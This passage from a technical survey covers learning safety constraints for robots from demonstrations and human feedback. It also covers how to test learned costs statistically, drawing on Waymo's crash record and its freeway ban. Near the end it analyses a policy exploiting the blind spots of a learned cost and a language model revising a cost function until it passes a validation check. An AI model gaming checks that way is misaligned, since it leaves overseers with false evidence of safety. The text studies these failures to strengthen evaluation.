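4. Train a constraint network to give these versions a positive average cost, while keeping the expert's steps at or below zero and close to the KKT conditions.

If a better version had been allowed throughout, an optimal expert would have used it, so it must break the constraint somewhere. This proof assumes a perfectly optimal expert, an exact model and exact values. In practice all three are approximate, but on five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected versions contained a violation. For the running cheetah, which had to stay in front of a certain position, none of the selected versions broke the limit at the first step and 83% were beyond it at the last, so a method that looked only one step ahead would have missed these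 violations.

The table shows the average number of violations in 1,000 steps. ICSDICE, the main earlier method for learning constraints from recordings alone, also needs data from policies that may have broken the constraint.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
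| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell by 35 to 97%. Reward rose for the hopper and for the ant with limited joint speeds, and fell on the other tasks. The constraint network learned only from safe data, but the policies in this comparison then trained on a mixed collection that included 200,000 steps from worse policies, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole process works without unsafe data. A separate test in four simple mazes comes closer to showing this, because an ordinary route planner used the learned constraint there. The learned unsafe regions overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE.

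The network needed both parts of the training signal. When trained on the generated routes alone, it ranked states well but rejected every step in the mixed collection, so the policies earned little or no reward. It was too permissive on four of the five tasks when trained with only the KKT conditions.

### What the demonstrators must be like

In most of these experiments, the expert was a program that already knew the constraint. Kim and colleagues trained theirs with the true cost, and Qadri and colleagues gave theirs the position of the obstacle. Such experts are nearly optimal, pursue exactly the stated reward and respect the constraint the learner must find. Human demonstrators meet these conditions less well, which may partly explain why the results with keyboard demonstrations were so much weaker.

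A driver may avoid a shortcut out of habit, or because nobody mentioned it. The learner will then forbid the shortcut, since it can't distinguish habit or ignorance from caution. Imperfect demonstrations are therefore likely to make the learned constraint too strict. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far back a robot was allowed to go from a single demonstration. For the cheetah robot, the estimate was −2.98, almost exactly the true limit of −3. For the ant robot, whose demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well, it was −2.05, which is too strict. Random errors do less damage than consistent ones. When Kim and colleagues added noise to their experts' actions, the learned constraint was no longer exact, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and got more reward.

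Mistakes in the reward have a similar effect. If the company's reward counts only deliveries but the drivers also took care not to jolt fragile parcels, every fast turn they avoided looks like one that a safety constraint forbids. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it. For the ant with limited joint speeds, violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. The predicted reward can be close to the true reward even when its slope, which the KKT conditions depend on, is far off. Training the network to match the slope as well reduced violations on all five tasks, but required access to the true reward's slope.

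Errors that make the constraint too strict reduce deliveries, and the company will probably notice. Unsafe demonstrations make the constraint too loose. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single recording of a robot in front of the emergency exit stops the method from forbidding that cell, because forbidding it would give the recording a probability of zero. Kim and colleagues' single-task method sets the budget to the expert's own cost, so if drivers block the exit for ten steps a shift, the trained robot may do the same. The company could ask someone to screen the recordings first, but that person would have to recognise a blocked exit as a problem.

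## Testing safety when no true cost is available

Suppose the warehouse company has trained a robot with a constraint learned from its drivers' recordings or its packers' judgments, and must now decide whether to use the robot on the warehouse floor. A researcher with a benchmark would run the trained policy and add up the true cost the benchmark defines. The company has no true cost, which is why it learned a constraint, so it needs another test.

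### The circularity in benchmark results

Researchers test most methods for unknown costs on tasks where the cost is known. They use the true cost both to score the finished policy and to produce the training data, either through scripted labels, as in the robot experiments of Chirra and colleagues, Low and Kumar, and Li and colleagues, or through experts trained with it. Li and colleagues defend scripted labels because they make results reproducible and because questioning people throughout training would be prohibitively expensive.

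Such tests show whether a method can recover a simple, consistent rule from limited information. They also reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Without the true cost, Li and colleagues would have counted the plain comparison model as a success, because its policies met the learned constraint.

However, these tests provide little evidence that a learned cost agrees with people's judgments. Suppose three packers object when the robot comes within 0.5, 1 and 2 metres of them, respectively. A majority vote reproduces the one-metre rule, and a learned cost could match that rule perfectly while the third packer objects to every pass at 1.5 metres. A benchmark has only one rule, so its scores can't reflect that objection. Adding random errors to scripted labels, as Li and colleagues did, imitates careless reviewers but not reviewers like the third packer, who consistently applies a different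 limit. Li and colleagues list the assumption of consistent, noise-free feedback as a limitation, and Chirra and colleagues recommend experiments with human subjects.

### Evidence from people and physical machines

Li and colleagues used human labels in their preliminary language-model experiment. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model to the starting model on harmlessness, and the average cost according to a learned cost model.

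| Training method | Preferred on harmlessness | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 82.1% | −3.03 |

RLSF had been the most cautious method on robot tasks with scripted labels. In this experiment, its model was the least harmless of the four, behind even the one trained only for helpfulness. Human labels may not explain the reversal, because text differs from robot control in many ways. Still, the result shows that a ranking based on scripted labels does not necessarily hold in other settings. Although people supplied the training labels, AI models judged the results.

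The experiment in which a robot arm lifted an open bag of sweets is better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the images by hand and counted spills on the real arm, so they didn't need a cost function to score the outcome. But the test was small. If sweets spilled in four of the 15 runs with the filter, the 95% confidence interval for the spill rate is about 8% to 55%. A spill is also something people agree on. Papadopoulos and Vouros used human demonstrators, but scored their policies with the benchmark's cost.

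A more complete test would have one group of people label the training runs and another judge the finished policy on a real machine. The second group should include people who work near the machine, since they may object to behaviour that the researchers consider safe.

### What a record without failures proves

Counting failures requires only someone who can recognise one. If each run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

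$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. After 300 shifts without an injury, the company can claim only that fewer than 1% of shifts cause an injury. With ten robots each working two shifts a day, a 1% rate would mean an injury every five days on average.

To support a limit of one injury in 10,000 shifts, the company would need about 30,000 shifts without an injury. Even a robot ten times safer than that limit has a 26% chance of injuring someone during such a test. Few companies could run the test before deployment, and running it on the warehouse floor would expose the packers to the risk it is meant to measure.

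The runs must also be independent. The cooling policy that ran a data centre for over 2,000 hours without breaking a limit did not pass 2,000 independent tests, because neighbouring hours share the same weather and much the same server load. More hours of mild weather would not test how the policy handles a heatwave. The bound also applies to only one fixed policy, so strictly the count of runs starts again after retraining.

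### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough to make crash counts informative. By Waymo's own analysis, they covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

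The human figure for injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own estimate of 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police.

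These comparisons are possible because Waymo publishes its mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that most companies don't, and without mileage nobody can turn their crash reports into crash rates. The IIHS researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates, covered incidents off public roads or did not describe real crashes.

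This record is still too short to compare death rates, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet show a statistically significant difference. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the $3/n$ rule would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on November 5. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would not distinguish these drives from uneventful ones. The DMV nevertheless called the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly driven into zones containing workers and equipment,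 according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 earlier cases, in April and May, of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. These led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the cars could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, fail to recognise the zone, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars entered construction zones again.

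The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so the 82% reduction doesn't measure how the cars behave at a freeway closure. A freeway crash count would also have missed the November incidents, because they didn't involve a crash.

The 16 entries, 13 in spring and three on November 5, fell on four days, with seven on a single day in May. Cars in a fleet that run the same software can make the same mistake when they meet the same cones, so treating the entries as 16 independent errors would misrepresent how often the software fails. Calculating a failure rate per closure would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

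Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo pools miles from different software releases because, it says, dividing them would weaken the statistics. It adds that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that it evaluates each release separately before deployment. These points are fair, but a pooled record still can't show whether the latest release has introduced a rare fault.

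### Near misses and searches for failures

Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so a short test yields more data on them. Suppose the robot injures nobody in 300 shifts but passes within 30 centimetres of someone in 12 of them. The estimated near-miss rate is 4% of shifts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 7%. To convert this into an injury rate, the company must know how often such a pass ends in an injury, and that can change with the policy. For example, a new policy that brakes late but reliably could cause more near misses but fewer injuries than the old one.

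It is often better to set a requirement that addresses the dangerous behaviour directly. The DMV did this when it told Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A lower overall crash rate would not meet that requirement.

The company can also create dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose a packer crouches in the robot's path in one shift out of 1,000. The company stages this 60 times with a dummy, and the robot hits it six times. This situation therefore adds an estimated $0.1 \times 0.001$ collisions per shift, or one collision in 10,000 shifts. Waiting for the situation to arise 60 times would take about 60,000 shifts.

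An automated search goes further by varying the situation in simulation. It might change the dummy's position, the lighting and the robot's speed, keep the versions with the smallest clearance, and vary those again. If the search draws situations $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ while real shifts produce them with distribution $p$, the failure rate can still be estimated by reweighting:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

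This works only if $q$ covers every situation that can cause a failure and the company knows how common those situations really are. Otherwise the search can provide examples to fix but not a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the situations that cause failures.

Waymo has used a related test that replays known failures. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's driving system. In simulation, the system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations that people handle badly, but it can't reveal mistakes that people rarely make, such as several cars following one another into the same closure.

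A search also needs a program that recognises failure. Contact with a dummy is easy to detect, but a search for small clearances would miss a robot that waits in front of the emergency exit, unless someone had already thought to check for blocked exits.

### Held-out judgments and calibration

For harms that no program recognises, the company can set aside some human judgments and compare the learned cost with them. It should first find out how well people agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5% of clips as unsafe and agree on 93% of all clips. That sounds high, but they would agree on 90.5% if they marked clips at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is

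$$\kappa = \frac{0.93 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.26,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When one reviewer marks a clip as unsafe, the other agrees only 30% of the time. A cost function that called every clip safe would agree with each reviewer on 95% of clips, more than they agree with each other. The company should therefore report results for unsafe clips separately, and have the reviewers discuss their disagreements before it treats either set of answers as correct.

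High agreement still doesn't guarantee a safe policy, as the plain comparison model showed on the Button task.

Conformal calibration uses held-out judgments to choose a threshold with a known error rate. For example, if the learned constraint gives each run a danger score, the company could use this method to set an alarm threshold that aims to miss at most 5% of unsafe runs.

1. Collect 99 unsafe runs that played no part in training.
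2. Sort them by danger score, from lowest to highest.
3. Set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and flag every run that scores at least that much.

If the next unsafe run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest of the original scores is therefore at most 5%. In general, with $n$ calibration runs and the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, the chance of a miss is at most $k/(n+1)$. This bound holds even if the learned constraint is poor, but a poor constraint will raise many false alarms.

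The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate. It also requires examples that were not used in the design process. PROCO's check against 100 unsafe examples resembles calibration. If the examples were fresh, passing the check would limit the chance of missing another unsafe example from the same source to about 1%. But the language model revises the cost function until it passes, so the final check no longer supports that figure. Even fresh examples may not give a usable guarantee, as happened with Haroon and Fleming's statistical test on most tasks.

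### Testing again after optimisation

A learned cost can pass all these tests and still fail once a policy has trained against it. Let $c$ be the true cost and $\hat c$ the learned one. For a policy $\pi$, the amount by which the learned cost underestimates the total is

$$J_C(\pi) - J_{\hat C}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) - \hat c(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The expectation depends on $\pi$, so testing $\hat c$ on an old policy's runs measures its error only in the states that policy visits. Training then shifts the policy toward states where the reward is high and $\hat c$ is too low.

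Suppose the learned cost function assigns no cost to close passes by crouching packers, which occur in 1% of the drivers' recorded shifts, and classifies the other 99% of shifts correctly. The new policy learns to squeeze past crouching packers because this saves time at no learned cost, and it does so in 40% of its shifts. The unchanged cost function now misclassifies 40% of shifts. The calibrated alarm also loses its guarantee, because the new unsafe runs no longer resemble the 99 in the calibration set.

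Li and colleagues measured the effect of collecting new labels as the policy changes. They used 18,000 judgments to train the cost model beforehand and 2,000 to update it during policy training. On Goal, with a budget of 20, the final true cost was 22.7 without the updates and 18.5 with them. On Push, with a budget of 35, it was 37.5 without them and 34.9 with them, although the two sets of results overlapped across training runs. RLSF asks for labels on unfamiliar runs for the same purpose.

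A stricter limit is a simpler precaution, but a designer without the true cost can't tell which limit is strict enough. When Li and colleagues trained the plain comparison model on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20, the true cost fell, but the balance of reward and safety was worse than PbCRL's.

Labels collected during training improve the cost, but they don't test the finished policy, because the policy was trained on that cost. The company therefore has to freeze the policy, record new shifts and have people judge them. A random sample of these shifts gives an estimate of the failure rate. A second sample, chosen for unusually high reward, is more likely to contain an unnoticed shortcut, but the company must leave it out of that estimate.

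If the policy fails, the company will retrain it and test it again, and each repeat makes an eventual pass weaker evidence of safety. A policy that fails in 1% of shifts has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 shifts without a failure. If the company tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The policy that passes therefore needs another test on new shifts, with the number of shifts and the pass mark fixed in advance.
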